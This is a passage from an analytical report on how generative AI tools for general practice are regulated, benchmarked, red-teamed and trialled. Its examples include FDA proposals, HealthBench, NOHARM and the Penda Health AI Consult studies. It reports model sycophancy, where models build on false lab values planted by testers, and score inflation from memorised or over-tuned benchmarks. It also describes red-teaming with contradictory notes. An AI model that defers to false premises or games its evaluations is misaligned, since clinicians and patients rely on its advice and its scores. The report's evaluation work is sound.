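4. It acts fully autonomously.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust insulin, is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.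 The amount of evidence needed, including evidence from a proposed competency assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, would depend on a function's position on the grid.

The FDA treats informing and directing as two ends of a continuum and judges an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the output less directive. It would also count too much caution as an error, as well as too little, since sending every patient to the emergency department does harm too. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency also asks about functions for generalists as opposed to specialists. This matters for the hypothetical tool because a GP is less likely than a cardiologist to notice bad advice about the heart.

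The hypothetical tool belongs on the second level because it names one diagnosis and one treatment. Its position on the other axis varies by patient, because the wrong cream for a mild rash does little harm while the wrong antibiotic can be fatal.

Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She says the probability of harm rises with autonomy because there is less oversight. This is true but incomplete, because a function's activity shows only who could stop an error. Like the four US criteria for decision support, the grid doesn't account for how often a tool makes errors. It can help decide how much evidence to demand from a supplier, but it can't replace a hazard analysis.

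### Objections to the grid

*GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing views. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, submitted one of the more detailed responses to the grid. It supports using two axes but objects to how the FDA has described them.

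It argues that neither manufacturers nor the FDA's reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a product on either axis, and it calls for objective criteria and worked examples. This criticism is fair, because the invented tool might write "consider amoxicillin" in one consultation and "start amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day" in the next, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about how directive it is.

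The Chamber also fears that a small difference in position could lead to a large difference in requirements, and that manufacturers would then design around the boundaries rather than the actual risk. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support had a similar worry.

Another objection, raised by the Chamber, is that the grid could become an unofficial classification system. US law already sorts devices into Classes I to III, and the Chamber wants the grid to guide risk management and evidence without determining a product's class or its route to market. Covington notes in a commentary for clients that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the three classes or how much evidence each region of the grid would require. If the FDA explained both, suppliers could plan their studies, but the grid would also look more like a classification system.

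Finally, the Chamber doesn't want the FDA to presume that functions for patients are riskier than functions for clinicians. It argues that the FDA should instead consider whether adequate safeguards, such as a qualified reviewer, come between the output and the clinical decision. This test is reasonable, but it often supports the FDA's concern, because patients who act on advice at home usually have no reviewer and may be less able than a clinician to recognise a bad answer.

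The grid also doesn't rate reversibility separately. A GP can stop a poorly chosen blood pressure tablet at the next visit, but a fatal allergic reaction is irreversible. Devanand and colleagues sort intensive care tasks into three tiers by reversibility, potential harm and the clinician judgement required. Their top tier includes drug dosing and autonomous treatment recommendations, which they would keep out of routine care for now. The six authors set the tiers by consensus and describe them as unvalidated. Their literature search ended in January 2025, so it missed the newest models.

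### A worked example: the allergy in the free text

Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the allergy field is empty and the only record is a sentence a doctor typed three years ago: "came out in hives after amoxicillin". The patient now has a chest infection, and the tool suggests amoxicillin.

All the figures in this example are invented. GPs use the tool in 1,000 consultations a week, and 10% of these, or 100, involve an antibiotic. Of those 100 patients, five (5%) have an allergy to the suggested drug that is recorded only in free text. The model misses 4% of these allergies, so it makes 0.2 dangerous suggestions a week. Clinicians miss half of those, or 0.1 a week, which is about five a year.

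The supplier then adds a rule-based check, separate from the language model, that searches the record for allergies and blocks the suggested drug if it finds one. If the check catches 90% of the dangerous suggestions that would otherwise get through, about one still gets through every two years.

This result looks more precise than it is. The table gives an invented range for each uncertain input and shows where better figures could come from.

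| Input | Value used | Source of a better figure | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations a week | 1,000 | Usage logs | Known |
| Consultations involving an antibiotic | 10% | Prescribing records | Known closely |
| Patients whose allergy is only in free text | 5% | Reading a sample of records by hand | 2–10% |
| Allergies that the model misses | 4% | Tests on realistic notes | 1–10% |
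| Dangerous suggestions that clinicians miss | 50% | Studies of GPs using the tool | 25–80% |
| Dangerous suggestions that the check misses | 10% | Tests on the model's own misses | 5–50% |

Only the first two inputs are easy to count. The other four are guesses until somebody measures them, and a small test still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the model misses 4 allergies in a test of 100 notes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The calculation gives one dangerous prescription in 77 years if every input is at the favourable end of its range, and about 21 a year if every input is at the unfavourable end. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate of one every two years is the middle of a very wide range.

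Multiplying the inputs also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which they probably don't. Many allergy checks read only the allergy field, which is empty here, so they would catch nothing. A check that searches free text might look for "allergic to amoxicillin" and miss "hives after amox", a kind of phrase the model is also more likely to miss. A check that catches 90% of all allergies might catch only half of those the model missed, which would result in between two and three dangerous prescriptions a year. GPs may also look less carefully once they know that the software checks for allergies.

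The calculation counts dangerous prescriptions, not injuries. A pharmacist may stop some of them, and many people with a recorded penicillin allergy turn out not to be allergic when tested. ISO 14971's guidance allows for this by separating the probability that a patient is exposed to a hazard from the probability that the exposure causes harm. The supplier also needs to know how often GPs make the same mistake without the tool. If they make it ten times a year, a tool that reduces this to five would be an improvement.

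The number of dangerous prescriptions also depends on how widely the tool is used. If GPs across the country used it in a million consultations a week (also an invented figure), the same error rate would produce about ten a week, even with the check, though a single practice might go years without seeing one.

Despite these weaknesses, the calculation shows that the supplier should test the allergy check on the model's own misses before paying for a more exact count of antibiotic prescriptions.

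### The safety case in outline

A safety case for this hazard starts with a claim that could be proved wrong. For example, the supplier might claim that, for adults in non-urgent consultations at the named practices, the current version of the tool leads to no more than one such prescription a year per 1,000 weekly consultations. This limit is invented, and the supplier would have to explain why it is acceptable.

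The argument is that three safeguards together keep the rate of prescriptions for drugs to which the patient is allergic below the limit. Each safeguard needs its own evidence and its own conditions under which the claim no longer holds.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely suggests a drug despite an allergy in free text | Repeated runs on notes that describe allergies in many different ways | Anyone changes the foundation model, prompt or retrieval |
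| The separate check catches most of the model's misses | A test on those misses alone | The record system changes its format, or the drug list goes out of date |
| GPs catch some of the rest | A study of GPs using the tool under normal time pressure | Other staff start to use it, or the practice shortens its appointments |

The supplier can't yet justify this claim. Its central estimate of about one every two years is below the limit, but the upper end of the range is about 20 times the limit, and nobody has produced the evidence in the second column. The supplier should say this in the safety case and restrict use of the tool until the results are available, for example by preventing it from naming antibiotics.

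The conditions in the third column matter more for a language model than for most medical products, because the owner of the foundation model can change it without the supplier's agreement. Without these conditions, a practice might rely on a safety case for a version of the tool that no longer exists.

### What critics object to

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away contrary evidence. She proposed that they try to show the product is unsafe instead. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

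The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the kind of danger it was meant to find. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. A supplier could make the same mistake by assuming that a tool is safe because thousands of doctors already use it.

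Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that because its argument was written down, the review could find where the reasoning had failed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on risk. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to record every doubt that could defeat a claim and to show how they resolved it. This answers part of Leveson's objection, but people who want to sell a product may still overlook the most damaging doubts.

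Defenders also point to the alternative, a fixed list of rules that every product must meet. This works well when engineers already know how a type of product fails. Nobody has that experience with language models in general practice, so a product could meet every rule and still miss the sentence about hives.

The lack of evidence is harder to answer. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, but the industry changed in many other ways at the same time. The argument for using safety cases for clinical tools rests mostly on the reasonable idea that a supplier should write down why it thinks its product is safe and let somebody else challenge the reasoning. DCB0160 gives the deploying organisation a chance to challenge it, but a practice that only copies the supplier's hazard log into its own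 will find nothing that the supplier missed.

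## Testing the tool before it reaches patients

A supplier can gather much of the evidence for its safety case without affecting anyone's care. Testers give the tool written cases, record its answers and compare them with a standard that doctors have set. They can do this thousands of times, and again whenever the tool changes.

### Exam questions and missing information

The cheapest tests use multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which a computer can mark in minutes. Language models now get nearly all of these questions right, but a high score shows little beyond medical knowledge. A low score would still be a good reason to reject a tool.

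Exam questions also contain everything the candidate needs, whereas the note on the 72-year-old woman with a headache was incomplete because her GP never asked about jaw pain or eyesight. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference makes exam results a poor guide to safety. It cites a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, in which three models, including GPT-4o, identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a curated description. The figure fell below 34.5% when people described the problem themselves. The paper also cites a study of 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. When researchers cut the history from complete to 20% complete, the rate at which a model flagged the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

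The article, from July 2026, is a perspective with no new data, and eight of its 13 authors list an affiliation with a company, Atman Labs. It is about AI that triages patients with little or no clinician involvement, whereas a GP using a tool made for clinicians would notice some of the missing information. Suppliers can still use the headache study's design by deleting a decisive finding from a note and checking whether the tool asks for it.

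The choice of cases can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where the system's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the others.

### Realistic cases

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 scenarios and about 48,000 marking criteria. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of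 the maximum.

An answer can lose points for an unclear explanation or for a missed heart attack, and the total score doesn't show which. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong.

HealthBench Professional is a harder version of HealthBench. According to Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmarks, its developers chose the cases from 15,079 candidates and over-represented, by a factor of about 3.5, those on which recent OpenAI models did badly. In about a third of the cases, doctors were trying to make a model fail. The scores below come from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, LLM Reference and AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional*, all of which collect results from other sources.

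| Who or what answered | Score (%) | Date of listing in 2026 | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 43.7 | May | Wizwand |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | May | Wizwand |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59 | May | Wizwand |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | July | LLM Reference |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.2 | October | AnotherWrapper |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.6 | October | AnotherWrapper |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.2 | October | AnotherWrapper |

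The doctors scored low even though they had unlimited time and web access and answered questions in their own specialty. This may partly reflect the marking, since a specialist can write a short answer that satisfies a colleague but misses many criteria.

The table is also a poor way to choose between companies. LLM Reference warns that the score for GPT-5.6 Sol is not comparable with the HealthBench scores that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Even if every model were marked the same way, OpenAI's would be at a disadvantage because the cases were chosen from those they did badly on. Other tests rank the models differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first on its healthcare index with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52.

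### Harmful recommendations and omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured harm directly, using 100 real electronic consultations. In these consultations, a doctor asks a specialist for advice based only on the patient's record, so the cases keep the gaps and distractions of real notes. For each case, doctors listed actions a clinician might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Specialists then rated each action's benefit against its harm. The NOHARM benchmark covers 4,249 actions with three ratings each. A tool can fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one.

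The researchers tested 20 language models and four widely used clinical tools that retrieve medical literature. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, like the missing bowel investigation in the anaemia case. The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates.

Even the worst system was better than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases. The realistic alternative to a tool, however, is a doctor's own judgement. In the same project, 101 doctors worked through the cases with and without AI, which tested the doctors as much as the tool.

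If the hypothetical GP tool had the lowest of these error rates and was used in 1,000 consultations a week, it would make 29 potentially severe errors a week. The actual number would probably be smaller, because every NOHARM case was difficult enough that a doctor consulted a specialist.

*IatroBench* (2026) also tests for omissions and scores the harm they could cause from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (helping people lower the risks of something they will do anyway), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while the DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini models each averaged 0.2. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several other scenarios, so a supplier that looked only at the model's overall average would not know which patients its omissions could harm.

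### Trying to make the tool fail

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They might put a contradiction in a clinical note, leave out the patient's kidney function or insist on a wrong diagnosis. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios, using edits to the wording, demographics and clinical details to stress the models. Average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI, on a scale from 0 to 1.

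Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest average, 0.973, but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged only 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. An average hides this kind of failure because it treats all lost points alike. Suppose one version of the GP tool gives 50 wrong answers a week, all trivial, and another gives 30, two of which could kill a patient. The second version is more dangerous, even though its accuracy is 97% and the first version's is 95%.

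Feier and colleagues conclude that the lowest score is a better guide to risk than the average. The lowest score is worth investigating, but it also depends on luck and on the number of scenarios, since a longer test gives a model more chances to fail. The study has other weaknesses. All nine authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models. GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and the automated judge, although people checked about 10% of the answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

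Some red-team tests check for sycophancy. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which testers put a made-up laboratory value, physical sign or diagnosis into the prompt. Models built their reasoning on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A GP who writes "gastroenteritis" about a young man with appendicitis could cause the same failure. But red-teaming can't show how often this would happen in practice, because testers choose cases that are likely to cause it.

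Testers should also run each case several times. A tool that gets a case right nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, but testers would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Many benchmarks use far fewer. *IatroBench*, for example, used five runs for 18 of its scenarios and a single response for the other 42. Rewording the cases is another useful check. Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases without changing the right advice, and every model did worse. Consistency isn't enough by itself, because a tool can give the same wrong answer every time.

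A tool may also work better for some patients than others. Testers can check this by changing a single detail in a note, such as the patient's ethnicity, and leaving the rest alone. Feier and colleagues report that errors rose by 10–20% on tasks about equity when they changed demographic details. This method isolates the effect of the detail, but it can't detect problems with the notes themselves. A patient who speaks little English may have a shorter note, and the tool may do badly because of what is missing. Testers have to compare error rates on real notes from each group to find such problems.

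### Unsafe steps towards a correct diagnosis

Most tests give the tool a whole case at once, but in real care, information arrives over hours or weeks. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (November 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues released the evidence in stages. At each stage, the AI system saw only what doctors could have known by then, and had to recommend tests and treatments and say whether to send the patient home. The study used 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from a US database and 108 written cases from a public benchmark. A language model judged every decision, and clinicians rated a sample so the researchers could correct the judge's figures.

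Of the runs on the Chinese cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%) included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% for the US admissions and 39.6% for the written cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model tested on its own, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was again omission, this time of urgent actions.

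The researchers also tested whether the systems could recover from a mistake. The systems fixed 24.8% of errors when told only that the decision was unacceptable, and 73.6% when given an explanation of the problem and the right action. However, they made a new, unrelated unsafe decision within two stages in 30.2% of the cases with an explanation, compared with 19.7% of those with only a rejection. Testers should therefore keep checking the tool's decisions after it accepts a correction.

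These rates come mostly from heart patients in hospital and don't transfer to general practice. Suppliers can still use the method there, because GPs also see patients repeatedly. A supplier could test its tool on a series of notes about the man with anaemia and check whether it recommends the bowel investigation at his first visit or only after he has lost weight. Suppliers may also now be building on newer models that none of these studies tested, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI had released by November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

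### Disagreeing graders and leaked questions

Clinicians often disagree about what counts as harmful. In a pilot for the same audit, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds whether each of 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. NOHARM's specialists agreed much more, with ratings within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they considered clearly appropriate or inappropriate. But their task was easier, because they rated specific actions and didn't have to decide what was missing from a free-text plan.

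Using a language model as the grader saves money but can distort the result in either direction. In Chen and colleagues' audit, the model judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians' ratings implied 23.5%. In the red-teaming study, GPT-5 graded too leniently when a sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of several models, partly because annotation by doctors is hard to scale. A jury could offset one model's errors, but models trained on similar text may make the same errors. With either method, a supplier should have doctors check a sample of the grades.

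A language model may score highly on a published benchmark because the internet text it learned from included the questions and answers. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping some NOHARM cases private. To see how memorisation would affect scores, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main study showed this pattern.

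A supplier can cause a similar problem without any leak. If its engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the tool passes the same 200 cases, the score on those cases will no longer predict how the tool does on other cases.

### The FDA's competency assessment

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 proposes combining many of these tests. The agency is concerned that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Exams for doctors have the same limitation, since they cannot cover every patient a doctor will meet. The FDA therefore suggests a two-part competency assessment. Benchmarking uses reusable tests outside clinical care, and clinical confirmation checks performance in realistic or actual use.

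HealthBench Professional shows why the FDA wants tests of the finished device and not just the foundation model. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% by itself and 59% as part of ChatGPT for Clinicians. The effect of a change can also be hard to predict. When Wu and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, general-purpose models improved but clinical retrieval tools got worse.

Innolitics, which sells testing services to device companies, lists the ten abilities that the FDA proposes to benchmark. The table gives a suggested test of each ability for the hypothetical GP tool.

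| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Describe a stroke, then an ordinary headache, and check that the tool sends only the first patient to hospital |
| Staying within scope | Ask about a child, although the tool is for adults |
| Handling uncertainty | Use a case on which guidelines conflict |
| Clinical knowledge | Ask for a treatment when the patient is pregnant |
| Gathering information | Remove jaw pain from the headache note |
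| Calculation | Ask for a dose when the patient has poor kidney function |
| Communication | Check whether the wording pushes the GP to accept the advice |
| Robustness | Repeat the note, reword it and change the order of the findings |
| Performance across groups | Compare errors by ethnicity, dialect and literacy |
| Acting in several steps | None, because the tool only makes suggestions |

The FDA wants suppliers to set their acceptance criteria before testing. It also wants the graders, including any language models, to be independent of both the supplier and the foundation model's developer.

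For clinical confirmation, the paper lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation. The supplier runs the tool on past patients' records. Testers know what happened to those patients, but not what they would have said if somebody had asked another question.
2. Shadow deployment. The tool runs on live cases, but clinicians don't see its output. This can reveal missing data and unexpected kinds of notes, but not how a GP would respond to the advice.
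3. Standardised patients. Trained actors play patients, so testers can repeat the same consultation, though an actor with a script may be clearer than a real patient.
4. Clinician adjudication. Doctors judge the tool's answers on real cases, with or without knowing where each answer came from.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. This is the only method on the list that can directly show what happens when the tool affects care.

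The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency is also undecided about what to compare a tool with. The options are a panel of clinicians, typical clinicians, or the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist. The choice could decide whether a tool passes. The agency also asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets, which would help with leaked questions.

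Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", which device companies must already do. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. She doubts that new names will make things clearer, especially when a supplier must document the tests in its existing quality system. Covington also finds the methods familiar and sees no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

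They are mostly right, and Lenz considers the methods reasonable. The newer idea is for every supplier to use the same benchmarks. Reviewers could then compare products directly, as Innolitics points out, whereas a supplier's own tests show only whether its product meets its own specification. But shared benchmarks are also more likely to leak, and they give suppliers a reason to optimise for the questions. Either way, the supplier still has to decide how many cases to test, and the FDA has asked for advice on that.

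### How many clean cases are enough

If a tool makes a severe error in a proportion *p* of consultations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with a test with no severe errors, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest compatible error rate is about 3/*n*.

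| Cases with no severe error | Upper bound on the error rate | Severe errors that the invented GP tool could still make |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 a week |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a week |
| 156,000 | 0.002% | 1 a year |

Finding no severe errors in 100 cases rules out only severe error rates above 3%. With 3,000 cases, the upper bound on the rate is 0.1% if there are no severe errors and about 0.16% if there is one. The rate is harder to bound for small groups of patients. If 5% of the 3,000 patients are over 85, the test includes only 150 of them, and finding no severe errors among them would still allow a rate of 2% in that group.

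The rule assumes that the cases are an independent random sample of real consultations and that the graders catch every severe error. If graders miss half of the severe errors, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Repeated runs and reworded versions of a case don't count as new cases. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks come from only 100 consultations, so a perfect score would be weaker evidence than a perfect score on 1,100 separate patients.

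Suppliers can reduce the number of test cases they need by testing known hazards separately. In the invented allergy example, five patients a week, or 260 a year, have an allergy to the suggested drug that is recorded only in free text. If the tool handled 780 such notes without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.4%, or one dangerous suggestion a year. That would meet the limit in the safety case even if the separate allergy check and the GPs caught nothing. The 780 notes would have to resemble real GP notes, and the method works only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

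Shadow deployment can catch some of the others. The GP practices would supply 3,000 consultations in three weeks, but if a doctor needed ten minutes to check each answer (also an invented figure), checking them all would take 500 hours. The supplier could have a language model pick out suspicious answers for doctors to read. The doctors would also need to read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many severe errors the model had missed.

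## Testing the tool with clinicians in real care

Tests on written cases show how often the tool is wrong. The patient's care also depends on the clinician, who may catch a bad answer, ignore a good one, or spend so long checking that the next patient gets less time. Testing therefore has to cover the tool and its users together.

### Why a model's score is a poor guide

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial of 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources, and the other had only those sources. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working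 alone scored 92%.

Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little from it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

A second trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about treatment and next steps, had better results. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case, which is a lot in a ten-minute GP appointment.

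Both trials used a model that is now several generations old, and neither involved real patients. Later trials suggest that the benefit depends on who uses the model and for what. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit for students, who presumably had more to learn from a model than qualified doctors do. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians who assessed skin conditions. Randomised trials now also cover specialist care. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compares assisted with usual care. None of these trials shows what would happen in general practice.

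Much of the literature doesn't test clinicians working with a model. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of models that recommend cancer treatment. Of these, 29 compared the model's recommendation with what a meeting of specialists had decided. Agreement reached 94% for some common cancers, but it can't show whether the specialists would have made better decisions using the model.

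### From hidden output to a randomised trial

A cautious supplier exposes patients to the tool in stages. Each kind of study is designed to answer a different question, so an outcome measure that works well for one can be useless for another.

| Study | What it can establish | Main cost | Outcome to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | How often the tool would be wrong on live cases | Connecting the software and reviewing its answers | Errors that reviewers rate as harmful |
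| Supervised pilot | What clinicians do with good and bad advice | A supervisor's time, and some risk to the first patients | Changed decisions, with a judgement on each change |
| Before-and-after or cluster comparison | Whether care differs with the tool | Training, and review of cases with and without it | Clinical errors, rated by reviewers who don't know who had the tool |
| Randomised trial | Whether the tool caused the difference | Recruiting and following up many patients | A patient outcome if it is common enough, otherwise rated errors |

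*Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* describes a shadow deployment of an AI system that interprets cases of fever. For four months, village health workers assessed cases without seeing the system's interpretations, so they could not have agreed with it out of deference. The organisers reported very high agreement but did not publish a percentage or the number of cases. In the next phase, the workers see the system's interpretations.

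Agreement between the tool and the GP is a weak outcome. Suppose the hypothetical GP tool disagreed with the GP in 100 of a week's 1,000 consultations. Either could be right, so a doctor would have to review those 100 cases. The doctor would also have to review a sample of the other 900, because the GP and the tool might have made the same mistake.

A pilot can reveal practical problems that testing with the output hidden from clinicians cannot. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, found several in the first month of using its tool, AI Consult, more widely. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also recorded the prescription only after the patient had left for the pharmacy, too late for a warning to be much use.

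Before-and-after studies are cheap, but they can easily make a tool seem responsible for improvements that had other causes. Penda added simple rule-based reminders to its record system in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, its adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so these figures don't show how much the reminders contributed.

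Comparing clinicians with and without the tool over the same weeks avoids this problem. Researchers usually assign clinicians or clinics, called clusters, rather than individual patients, because a GP who learns something from the tool will still know it when treating comparison patients. Random assignment also prevents keen users from all ending up in one group.

### Harmful advice from the first version of AI Consult

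In the first version of AI Consult, the clinician clicked a button and GPT-4o commented on the case. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these.

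The reviewers judged that 99% of the tool's answers fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Only 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate content, such as a misreading of "FGC" ("fair general condition") as "female genital circumcision". But 115 answers (7.8%) included a harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. An answer could mostly follow the guidelines and still include one.

Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases from this version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of that result was about 1 in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, or the tool changed between reviews. A supplier whose own staff find no harm in a pilot should ask outsiders to review the same cases.

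Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). In another 362 cases, they kept a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful advice. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the helpful advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice.

Inertia may explain part of this difference. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns, they found that in many of them the tool's advice supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can adopt such advice by leaving the plan unchanged, whereas adopting helpful advice usually means changing it.

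Follow-up found no harm to patients from the advice. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the tool made care better or worse. Sivanathan and colleagues cite the study as an example of high average performance obscuring rare harm. That is a fair reading of the 99% figure, but the tool also fully or partly reduced a risk in 118 cases, more than the 67 in which clinicians adopted harmful advice.

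### Fewer errors with the second version

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version of the tool that checks every visit in the background. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but does not have to act on it. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics.

Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't. They report 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, but the two groups in their table, which covers the main period from 1 March to 18 April, add up to 39,579 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

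| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

One fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits implies that the rate fell from about 35% to 29%. Treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%, so the reviewers still saw a treatment error in roughly half the visits with the tool.

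At first, the clinicians ignored many of the alerts. Penda ran the tool in shadow mode for the comparison group, so it knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

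The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, with a confidence interval that included no effect, and 12.7% after the coaching began. The larger reduction reflects the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, so a practice that buys only the software shouldn't expect it.

Among the cases that Penda's staff reported as safety incidents, one patient in each group died. The patient in the group with the tool was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool issued red alerts advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when alerts didn't display reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent tool logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see.

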